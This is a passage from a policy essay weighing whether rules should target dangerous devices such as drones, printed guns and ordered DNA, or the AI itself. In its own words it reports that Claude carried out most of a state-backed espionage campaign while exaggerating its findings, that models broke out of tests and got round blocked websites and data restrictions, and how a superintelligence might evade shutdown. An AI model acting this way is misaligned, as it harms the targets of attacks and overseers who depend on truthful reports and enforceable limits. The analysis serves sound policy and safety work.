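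*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude frequently exaggerated what it had found, so the operators had to check its claims.

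These are examples of Lanier's first case, in which people are in charge. They matter to his argument mainly through claim 1, because an agent that does most of the work lets the same few operators attack many more targets. They are weaker evidence that an agent could act without operators. People did a small share of the work in the 2025 campaign, but that share included deciding whom to attack and whether Claude's reports were true. If an agent has poor judgement, those decisions may be the last tasks it can take over.

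### Expert opinion on loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official view. In it, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) concluded in February 2026 that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. More than 100 experts helped write the report and had full discretion over its content, though 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated an advisory panel. heise's German news summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, also notes their finding that AI systems had become better at operating autonomously and that the risk remains.

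The experts' conclusion fits the later incidents better than the headlines about rogue AI did. When Anthropic's models reached real systems, people found out, ended the tests and changed the arrangements, so they were still able to regain control. But the experts wrote before METR measured a time horizon of a working week and before either company had disclosed that its models had broken out of tests. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence that a model is safe.

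Some researchers think even this assessment gives too much weight to capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power depends on what people permit a system to do, and that auditing, monitoring and limited permissions can keep people in control even as models improve. The 2026 disclosures complicate this view but don't refute it. A mistake about an internet connection gave the models access nobody intended, and in the Philadelphia case monitoring took months to detect the problem. But Anthropic responded by removing the access, and there is no sign that any model prevented this.

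Naam disputes how fast agents are improving. If the companies' records are a better guide than METR's chart, agents are improving on real work much more slowly than many forecasts assume, and the missing abilities may take years to arrive. OpenAI's 80% figures make that a reasonable inference. At lower reliability, the same records are less reassuring, since the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months and an attacker can tolerate a system that often fails.

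### The seven functions

The scores below combine this evidence with the evidence on drones and cars. "Shown" means a system has performed the function in the real world without continuous human help. "Partly shown" means it has performed the function only in a test, performed only part of it, or needed substantial support.

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form and keep a plan | Partly shown | Week-long programming tasks about half the time, but weak judgement and much lower success on office work |
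| Obtain money and accounts | Partly shown | Many RepliBench tasks passed and a shop run without regular losses, but with trouble at identity checks and capital from the owners |
| Get devices made | Not shown | Models have ordered goods and run laboratory robots only through channels that people set up |
| Direct them in the physical world | Shown | Autonomous drones and driverless taxis |
| Coordinate many | Partly shown | Fleets and battlefield networks, with people still involved |
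| Replace losses | Not shown | Tests cover copies of software and not devices |
| Continue when people try to stop it | Partly shown | Agents get round passive restrictions, but no public case of one outlasting a determined human team |

The only "shown" rating is for specialised software, and most of the agents' abilities appear in other rows. This separation offers little protection, because an agent could in principle use an autopilot as one of its tools, but someone would have to show that the combination works.

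No public demonstration of the whole sequence appears to exist, even with harmless devices. The closest candidates each leave out most of it. The shop had no opponents apart from mischievous customers, the cyber incidents involved no physical devices, and armies bought and launched the drones over Ukraine. So nobody has refuted or confirmed claim 2 on the wider reading. Confirming it would require the best agents to fail a fair test of at least one function, and no test has been published for getting devices made or for replacing them.

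## How access to dangerous tools and materials is controlled

No AI agent has yet shown that it can get dangerous devices made or replace the ones it loses, but people do both. Lanier accused the technology world of avoiding the political problem of how to stop them. The problem is uncomfortable because most of the devices he had in mind are useful, and hardly anyone who owns a 3D printer will ever make a weapon with it. A rule strict enough to stop the few who would is a nuisance to everyone else, and it gives some official or company the power to refuse, watch or punish them. Lanier didn't say who should hold that power or how much they should have.

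### Where a government can act

A government can act at eight points between the raw material and the harm, and different people pay at each.

| Point | What a government can do | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Restrict ingredients or components | Everyone who needs them for something else |
| Manufacture | License makers, or require machines that refuse certain jobs | Makers, and customers whose lawful jobs the machine refuses |
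| Sale | Check buyers and keep records | Sellers and buyers, in time and privacy |
| Possession | Require registration, or ban the device | Owners, nearly all of them harmless |
| Use | Forbid certain places, times or purposes | Lawful users |
| Detection | Install sensors, collect reports | Taxpayers, and the people under observation |
| Defence | Stop an attack or limit the damage | Taxpayers, and bystanders if the defence goes wrong |
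| Punishment | Prosecute | Offenders, though their victims have already paid |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people buy a certain device each year, ten of them intend serious harm, and a check at the shop takes 15 minutes. The checks take 250,000 hours of buyers' time, or about 140 working years. If they stop half of the dangerous buyers, that is 50,000 hours for each one stopped. The checks would be worth that time if each of those buyers could have killed thousands of people, but not if each could only have broken a window. Punishing offenders afterwards puts almost no burden on lawful owners, but it comes too late for the victims and doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die.

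This arithmetic helps explain why governments treat drones, guns and DNA so differently. It doesn't settle how strict governments should be, because people disagree about how much it matters to lose an hour or have their purchases recorded.

### Drones

In the United States, owners must register any drone weighing more than 250 grams with the Federal Aviation Administration. Most registered drones must also have Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes Remote ID as a digital licence plate in *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety*. The police are supposed to be able to use the signal to find the operator.

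Drone owners who couldn't comply with the Remote ID rule by the original deadline had until March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*. That June, GAO published *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*. The police agencies its auditors contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and the FAA had few resources to teach them, MeriTalk reported. Finding the operator was still one of the hardest parts of responding to an unauthorised flight, and many local forces may have no equipment that can read the signal.

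The auditors studied how the police might use Remote ID, so their work doesn't show whether it has prevented any attacks. Like a licence plate, Remote ID is most useful against people who aren't hiding, such as a hobbyist who strays too close to an airport. Those people cause most of the trouble with drones, but Lanier wasn't worried about them. Hobbyists object to the surveillance because the signal tells strangers where the operator is standing. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that this is an unconstitutional search.

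Limits on sale are weaker. An American can buy a consumer drone without a background check. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, but it was worried about foreign governments, not customers, and shops could keep selling models it had already approved.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American drone market, voluntarily built the control closest to what Lanier wanted, then removed it. The company used to program its drones not to enter restricted areas, a technique called geofencing. In January 2025 it replaced the block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that the operator is responsible for the flight. Warwick reports in *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations* that the removal is a safety concern, and that an FAA-backed analysis of drone traffic also found drones flying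 above the permitted height.

American law restricts who may stop a drone, even one that threatens a crowd. It treats drones as aircraft, so a homeowner who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. Jamming a drone's radio is usually illegal too, and may interfere with other people's communications. Until December 2025, only a few federal departments had clear authority to disable a dangerous drone. Congress then extended that authority to state and local police who complete federal training. In July 2025, it had already set aside $500 million to help states detect and stop drones.

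Armed groups elsewhere were by then using drones against the police. On 21 August 2025 a drone struck a police helicopter in Amalfi, in north-western Colombia, and at least twelve officers died. President Gustavo Petro blamed dissidents of the FARC, the guerrilla army that had made peace in 2016. In October drones dropped explosives on a prosecutors' office in Tijuana, Mexico, damaging vehicles. Both attacks fit Lanier's first case, in which people are in charge, and both needed only a few drones. They also show the limits of registration, which does little to stop a group already at war with the police. Against such a group, a government depends on detection and defence, which cost the most and leave the least time to act.

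### Printed firearms

The nearest real example to Lanier's printed drone is the home-made gun. Americans call a gun without a serial number a "ghost gun", because the police can't trace it to a buyer. Most of the legal argument has been about kits of parts. Police reported 1,600 ghost guns in connection with crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures from the court's opinion cited in Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025).

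In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treats many gun kits as guns. According to Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a company that sells a kit that can readily be made into a working gun must have a federal licence, check the buyer's background, record the sale and put serial numbers on the gun. WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks* reports that the company must also verify that the buyer is at least 21.

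Two individuals, a producer, a retailer and the Firearms Policy Coalition challenged the rule, arguing that the Gun Control Act of 1968 gives the Bureau no power to redefine a firearm to include hobbyists' kits. The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok on 26 March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion could uphold it by finding that the Act covers at least some kits. The Court didn't decide which kits the rule can reach, and Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that the justices left room for challenges over particular products. Kits that take special tools or expertise to assemble may fall outside the rule.

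*A Disappointing, But Narrow, SCOTUS Ruling* (2025), in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, complained that the press had called the rule a ban, when neither the Bureau nor the court had banned any firearm. That is correct, and the rule is a good example of control at the point of sale, because an adult who passes the check can still buy the kit. Gun groups also argued that the rule burdens hobbyists for little benefit, since criminals mostly use ordinary guns.

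It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked. By the Bureau's count, police recovered and submitted for tracing 27,490 suspected home-made guns in 2023, the first full year after the rule took effect. The large increase from 2021 doesn't show that the rule failed, because kits sold before the rule were still in circulation, the lawsuit left sellers unsure whether they had to comply, and police may have become better at reporting such guns. A fair test would compare sales and crimes over several years after March 2025, when the court removed most of that doubt.

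The rule also does little about 3D-printed guns, because somebody who prints a gun at home doesn't buy a kit from a seller who would have to check them. According to WHYY, police believe the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan in 2024 was 3D-printed, not built from a kit. Federal law forbids guns that a metal detector can't find, but it generally lets people make guns for themselves.

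Some states have therefore tried to intervene before a gun is printed. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Opponents say this punishes speech, and a file is much easier to copy than a gun is to smuggle. A bill in the New York legislature would require background checks on people who buy printers capable of making guns. In 2025 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, asked the printer company Creality to install software that recognises gun parts and refuses to print them. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, proposed in January 2026 to require such blocking by law.

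Making 3D printers block gun parts is harder than making colour photocopiers block banknotes, which they have done for decades. Central banks design banknotes so that machines can recognise them. Gun parts aren't designed that way, and many are hard for software to distinguish from harmless parts. Software strict enough to catch them will also block plumbing fittings and camera mounts, and loosening it will let gun parts through. A printer that sends every file to a company for checking would also reveal to that company what its customers make. These proposals are too new for there to be evidence of their effect, so the case for them depends on whether recognition can be made accurate enough for ordinary owners to tolerate it.

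### Ordered DNA

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters, and the company sends back the molecule. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, so suppliers that screen their orders check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason to order, and compare the sequence with a list of sequences of concern. If either check raises a doubt, the supplier follows it up before shipping anything.

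Harmless orders vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so most alarms will be false. Suppose that one order in 100,000 is malicious and that a screening program flags 90% of malicious orders and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and usually the malicious one. Checking the customer makes this workable, because a known laboratory with a good reason for its order can clear most false alarms quickly. It also requires customers to tell a company what they are working on.

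American policy on nucleic acid screening has changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal funding. The US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates the resulting framework to April 2024. In May 2025 a new executive order required departments to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

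The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use a screening program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their programs by trying to deceive them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

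Benchtop DNA synthesisers are the clearest existing example of a physical tool designed to block unauthorised jobs. New machines will have to reject any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. This kind of control is easier for DNA than for gun parts, because software can compare a DNA sequence with a list, whereas gun parts have no standard shape.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Science*, quotes critics who welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA but saw gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its wording vague and expects it to give biosafety officers a lot of work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies to new machines and only encourages manufacturers to take back old ones. She also worries that it concentrates on synthesis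 and leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

The policy's largest gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private laboratories may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private laboratories has little reason to. Screening costs money, so companies that do it are at a disadvantage unless a law binds their rivals too. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

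The UK government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose binding duties on sellers, subject to approval by the European Parliament and the member states. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists New Zealand among the others working on the problem and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them.

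In the best-known audit, Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tested had shipped orders that screening should have stopped. This shows that a company's claim that it screens orders is weak evidence that its screening works, which is a good reason for NIST to run its own tests. However, the audit came before the new policy, and one experiment can't show how often suppliers miss a real threat.

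Few audits of this kind are public, partly because the results could help the wrong people. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, meeting both targets exactly would still leave 28% of all companies unable to recognise a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Keeping the identities of those companies secret has some value, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the system is improving.

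### People helped by AI

Lanier's two cases leave out a third, in which an AI advises people who intend harm but lack skill. Researchers call the effect uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with AI help than with ordinary sources such as web search. Uplift affects every control described above, because those controls are easier to run if few of the people who get past them know what to do next.

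The most careful trials have been in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best available AI models, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without instructors, in the same kind of laboratory, on tasks like those involved in producing a virus.

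Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Chance could easily produce this difference, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measurements favoured the AI group. Its members did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, but the uncertainty interval included no benefit. Hong and colleagues built the model after the trial because the planned comparison had so few successes, so its estimate deserves less weight. Over time, people with AI came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while people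 without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, like the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, so some people failed before their manual skill mattered. On one task, only 29 of the 77 participants had followed a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, although the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most capable. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial might find more uplift.

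*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a computer-based trial. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which experts' scores were available. The models often did even better on their own. The trial was less strict than the laboratory one because the researchers randomly assigned only the people with technical backgrounds, switching the other ten back and forth between the two conditions, and everyone knew whether they had AI. But the design alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

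The two trials' results are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is a different task from carrying it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such numbers directly, and adds that uplift depends on who receives it. A lone amateur mainly gains information and is still held back by a lack of practical skill. An organised group can turn the same information into results by pooling its members' skills and equipment. By that reasoning, a trial of novices working alone may understate the danger from a group like Aum.

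*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates earlier trials, most of which were small. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and the other with 30 experts, found no significant difference. A laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive. Tests of two Claude models from 2025 gave ratios of 2.53 and 1.70.

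*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial, from November 2026, which compared a new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan with one model or the other, and did no laboratory work. Beam's developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift. But every participant had an AI, so the trial could at most show which model helped more. Testing whether either one helps would have required a group without AI. The developers also acknowledge that the sample was very small, with one extreme result, and that the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant.

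The best evidence is about models that are now more than a year old. In mid-2025, AI made novices much better at answering hard biology questions and perhaps slightly better at laboratory work. The effect on laboratory work was small partly because the models gave bad advice. Their advice has since improved, so it would be risky to assume the effect is still small.

### What stands in the way

Physical control is weakest where people can make a dangerous item at home from ordinary supplies, as with 3D-printed guns. There is no seller to keep a record, and it would be difficult to build a printer that reliably recognises gun parts. Many Americans also regard making a gun as a right and would oppose a rule requiring such printers even if the detection software worked perfectly.

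Police still have to be trained and equipped to deal with drones, and they have to stop a small, fast aircraft within minutes without dropping it on a crowd. Since 2025, these problems have been bigger obstacles than a lack of attention or money. More money would help with training and equipment much sooner than with stopping drones safely.

The remaining obstacles are easiest to remove for DNA screening. The technique exists, and the largest suppliers want a law. Politicians are also paying attention. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the White House reviving work it had earlier cut. Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) still calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats. Hopkins blames congressional gridlock and the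 limits of American jurisdiction, and warns that companies might capture the regulator.

A House bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening standards, according to the text on congress.wiki. That is 1% of what Congress set aside for stopping drones. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders and submit to audits, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In mid-November 2026 NTI was still urging Congress to merge the pending bills and pass the result early in the next session. Gronvall also favours spending more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural epidemic as well as after an attack.

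## Whether rules should aim at the device, the user or the AI

Controls on drones, gun kits and DNA orders all have gaps, but most of these controls would hinder an AI as well as a person, which makes claim 3 attractive. The modest version of the claim is that actuator-level control should come first. Lanier wrote the bolder version, that aiming at the AI is "totally misdirected". Many arguments for the bolder version support only the modest one.

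Lanier says little about rules aimed at the user. Governments license pilots, check gun buyers' records and imprison offenders, and these measures all assume a person the police can find and punish. An AI isn't such a person, but it still has to pose as a customer when it buys something, so a supplier who asks who is ordering and why may stop it. Models had trouble with identity checks in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests.

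### Defences downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed recent case for claim 3 in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool like electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades and remain under people's control. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where an attacker would use its output.

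Their main reason is that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password might ask an AI for a friendly, persuasive email, which marketing departments also request every day. Refusing all such requests to stop the criminal would make the model useless to marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. To guard against biological weapons, they would focus on purchases of materials and suppliers' screening of orders. The same argument applies to Lanier's drones, since an AI asked to coordinate two hundred small aircraft can't easily tell a light show from an attack.

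Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against an AI that acts against its developers' wishes. They call a catastrophe of that kind "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. No measurement could do the same for the risk of nuclear war. If AI catastrophe is like the asteroid, that is a good reason to pay for the research, but it doesn't settle what governments should do before the results come in.

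Unlike Lanier, Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in AI-level control, because they think training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual offenders. But they object to relying on it, and object more strongly to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the licences, and that a single flaw could expose everyone if they all depended on the same few models.

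The argument about context was stronger for chatbots than it is for agents. An agent that carries out most of an operation has most of the context, and so does the company that runs the agent. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign from how certain accounts were using Claude, and it closed those accounts. But when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company monitors how they use it.

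*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They give three marks of such action: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They add that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so limits on release can gain only months, which governments should use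 to strengthen defences.

The comparison with uranium is a good argument for controlling things instead of software, but only where the things are scarce. DNA orders go through a limited number of suppliers, so governments can control access there. Home-printed guns have no such bottleneck, and their design files spread as easily as an AI model's. The three marks also don't separate rules on devices from rules on AI. A background check on every drone buyer would come before any harm and would fall almost entirely on innocent people. The same is true of screening DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Their support for screening must therefore rest on its low cost and good results, which other controls may not share.

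They also concede that slow adoption, which may protect workers from AI, doesn't protect victims of an attack, because an attacker has no organisation to retrain first. They define resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and concede that governments have neglected it. Resilience requires Congress, federal agencies, hospitals and small businesses to act together, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with an order. Much of what they propose instead of AI-level control therefore doesn't exist yet.

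Several people who see AI differently have reached similar policies. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticises a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard the files of the most powerful models and build safeguards into those models. She thinks a serious attempt to enforce this would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging", and prefers resilience, though she admits it is imperfect. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects arriving gradually doesn't show that AI is normal. But it accepts that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more dangerous for a country to slow its defenders down while attackers improve.

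Even people who plan for AI takeover want controls on devices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers scenarios in which people can't regain control of an AI, and recommends regulating dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Monitoring bioengineering equipment, for example, would leave a rogue AI with fewer ways to attack and also make a catastrophe caused by terrorists less likely. So someone can accept the modest version of claim 3 without sharing Lanier's low opinion of AI.

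### Two arguments against preparing for takeover

The bold version also needs an argument that AI-level control would add little. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs two such arguments from newspapers and magazines, along with a Distraction Argument that bears on claim 4. The paper isn't neutral, since Risto Uuk, one of its seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the danger of AI takeover. But it states each argument as a list of premises, which readers can check.

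The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the weaknesses of the people who design, use and regulate AI, such as carelessness, greed and lack of foresight. It runs as follows:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the threat in this way.
4. They have good reason to reduce those frailties anyway.
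5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues challenge premise 1 by imagining research groups that each work responsibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that combining the results carelessly is also a human frailty, but if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Premise 2 assumes that people can overcome their frailties well enough, which is doubtful when leading experts disagree so widely about AI's dangers that at least one camp must be badly wrong. Premise 5 is the weakest, because a society can work on both problems at once and may have to study possible disasters to learn which human mistakes would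 lead to them.

Lanier's reasoning has the same form, with actuators in place of frailty. In this version, no physical harm occurs without an actuator, so controlling actuators can prevent the harm. Governments have reason to control them anyway, so there is little need to control AI. The first step here is almost true by definition, but only because Lanier uses "actuator" so broadly that no government could control all of them. If a government controls only some, an attacker may use another.

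The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument has a simpler structure:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, people's control of the resources it needs, the automation of the whole economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

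On this view, people can prevent the threat by making good decisions at those checkpoints. Pinker's advice for the first was "don't build one."

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the AI exists would fail, because a superintelligence could make money, persuade people to help it, break into military systems and keep copies of itself in case of a shutdown. They consider the decision to build it a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. New abilities sometimes surprise even the developers, and competing companies have a motive to play down danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading laboratories joined.

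The objections to the later checkpoints rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at almost everything. They apply much less to today's agents. When Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during tests, staff could still cut off their access. But people may fail to use an opportunity to intervene, whether the system is weak or strong. Knight Capital's staff, for example, received 97 warning emails before the market opened and didn't act on them.

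The list of checkpoints is also a poor argument for leaving AI out of policy. Keeping an AI away from weapons may be actuator-level control, but two of the other checkpoints, deciding whether to build the AI and keeping the power to shut it down, are AI-level control. Someone who relies on having several checkpoints has no reason to give up those two.

### What each kind of control adds

An example with invented numbers shows when AI-level control is worth having. Suppose people make 90 of every 100 attempted attacks and AI systems make 10. Device control stops 80% of all attempts. AI control stops half of the attempts by AI and none of those by people. With both in place, an AI's attempt must get past each control, so its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The table gives the number of successful attempts, first for this mix of attackers and then for others.

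| Who makes the 100 attempts | Device control alone | AI control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 by people, 10 by AI | 20 | 95 | 19 |
| 10 by people, 90 by AI | 20 | 55 | 11 |
| 10 by people, 90 by AI that can switch means | 65 | 55 | 33.5 |

In the last row, the AI can switch to another device when it can't get the one it wanted, so device control stops only 30% of its attempts. With device control alone, 63 of the AI's attempts and 2 of the people's succeed.

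The first row represents the world as Lanier saw it. A government that already controls devices prevents only one more attack by adding AI control, and might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. In the second row, adding AI control prevents nine more attacks, but device control is still much better if the government can choose only one measure. In the third row, adding AI control prevents 31.5 more attacks, and AI control is the better single measure.

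If the AI can't switch to another means of attack, device control alone works better than AI control alone, whatever the mix of attackers. If it can, AI control alone works better once AI systems make more than 80 of the 100 attempts. Claim 3 therefore depends more on substitution, an attacker's ability to replace one means with another, than on the mix of attackers.

People also switch methods when one is blocked or fails. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed. Device control might therefore stop fewer than 80% of human attempts too, but this alone doesn't make AI control more useful, because AI control has no effect on an attacker who isn't using AI.

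Almost all the evidence that AI systems can find another means when one is blocked comes from software. Anthropic's models worked around blocked websites and restrictions on data, but nobody has shown an AI replacing a physical device it lost access to. Nobody has shown that an AI can get dangerous devices made, either. The present is therefore probably closer to the first row than to the third, though that could change even if the devices stay the same.

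The table leaves out people who get help from AI. Suppose half of the 90 human attempts in the first row depend on such help, and AI control also stops half of those. With both controls, 14.5 attempts then succeed instead of 19. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that half is far too optimistic, because attackers can turn to open-weight models. The objection matters a good deal, because if AI control stopped only a tenth of the AI's attempts in the last row, both controls together would leave 58.7 successes, hardly better than the 65 with device control alone.

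### When the software is part of the weapon

The example treats the device and the AI as separate targets for rules, but an autonomous weapon contains both. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give the best modern defence of claim 3, explicitly set military AI aside, so their argument doesn't cover the kind of machine Lanier began with.

In November 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which a company unveils palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill. Others obtain the drones and send swarms to murder politicians and then students, and nobody can establish who sent them. This is almost exactly Lanier's scenario. Russell and the institute, who were also worried about AI takeover, showed the film to diplomats in Geneva to argue for a ban on such weapons.

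Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military technology, thought the film was misleading. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), he disputed four of its assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones, that nobody would develop a good defence, that armies couldn't keep the drones away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise so large an attack. Russell and several colleagues replied in the same magazine that the danger was real. None of the four assumptions is about how clever the software is. On this subject, people who fear AI takeover and their critics were already arguing about production, defence and access, as Lanier wanted.

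But a ban on autonomous weapons has to cover the software. The same drone might be legal with a pilot and illegal without one, and it would look the same from the outside either way, as Kallenborn said of the Kargu-2. An inspector can't learn which decisions the drones' software makes by counting them, and an update could change those decisions overnight. A government could avoid this problem by limiting all small armed drones, piloted or not, but armies that depend on piloted drones would be unlikely to agree. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limiting the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. Such rules apply to a device and its software together, so they fit neither side of Lanier's distinction.

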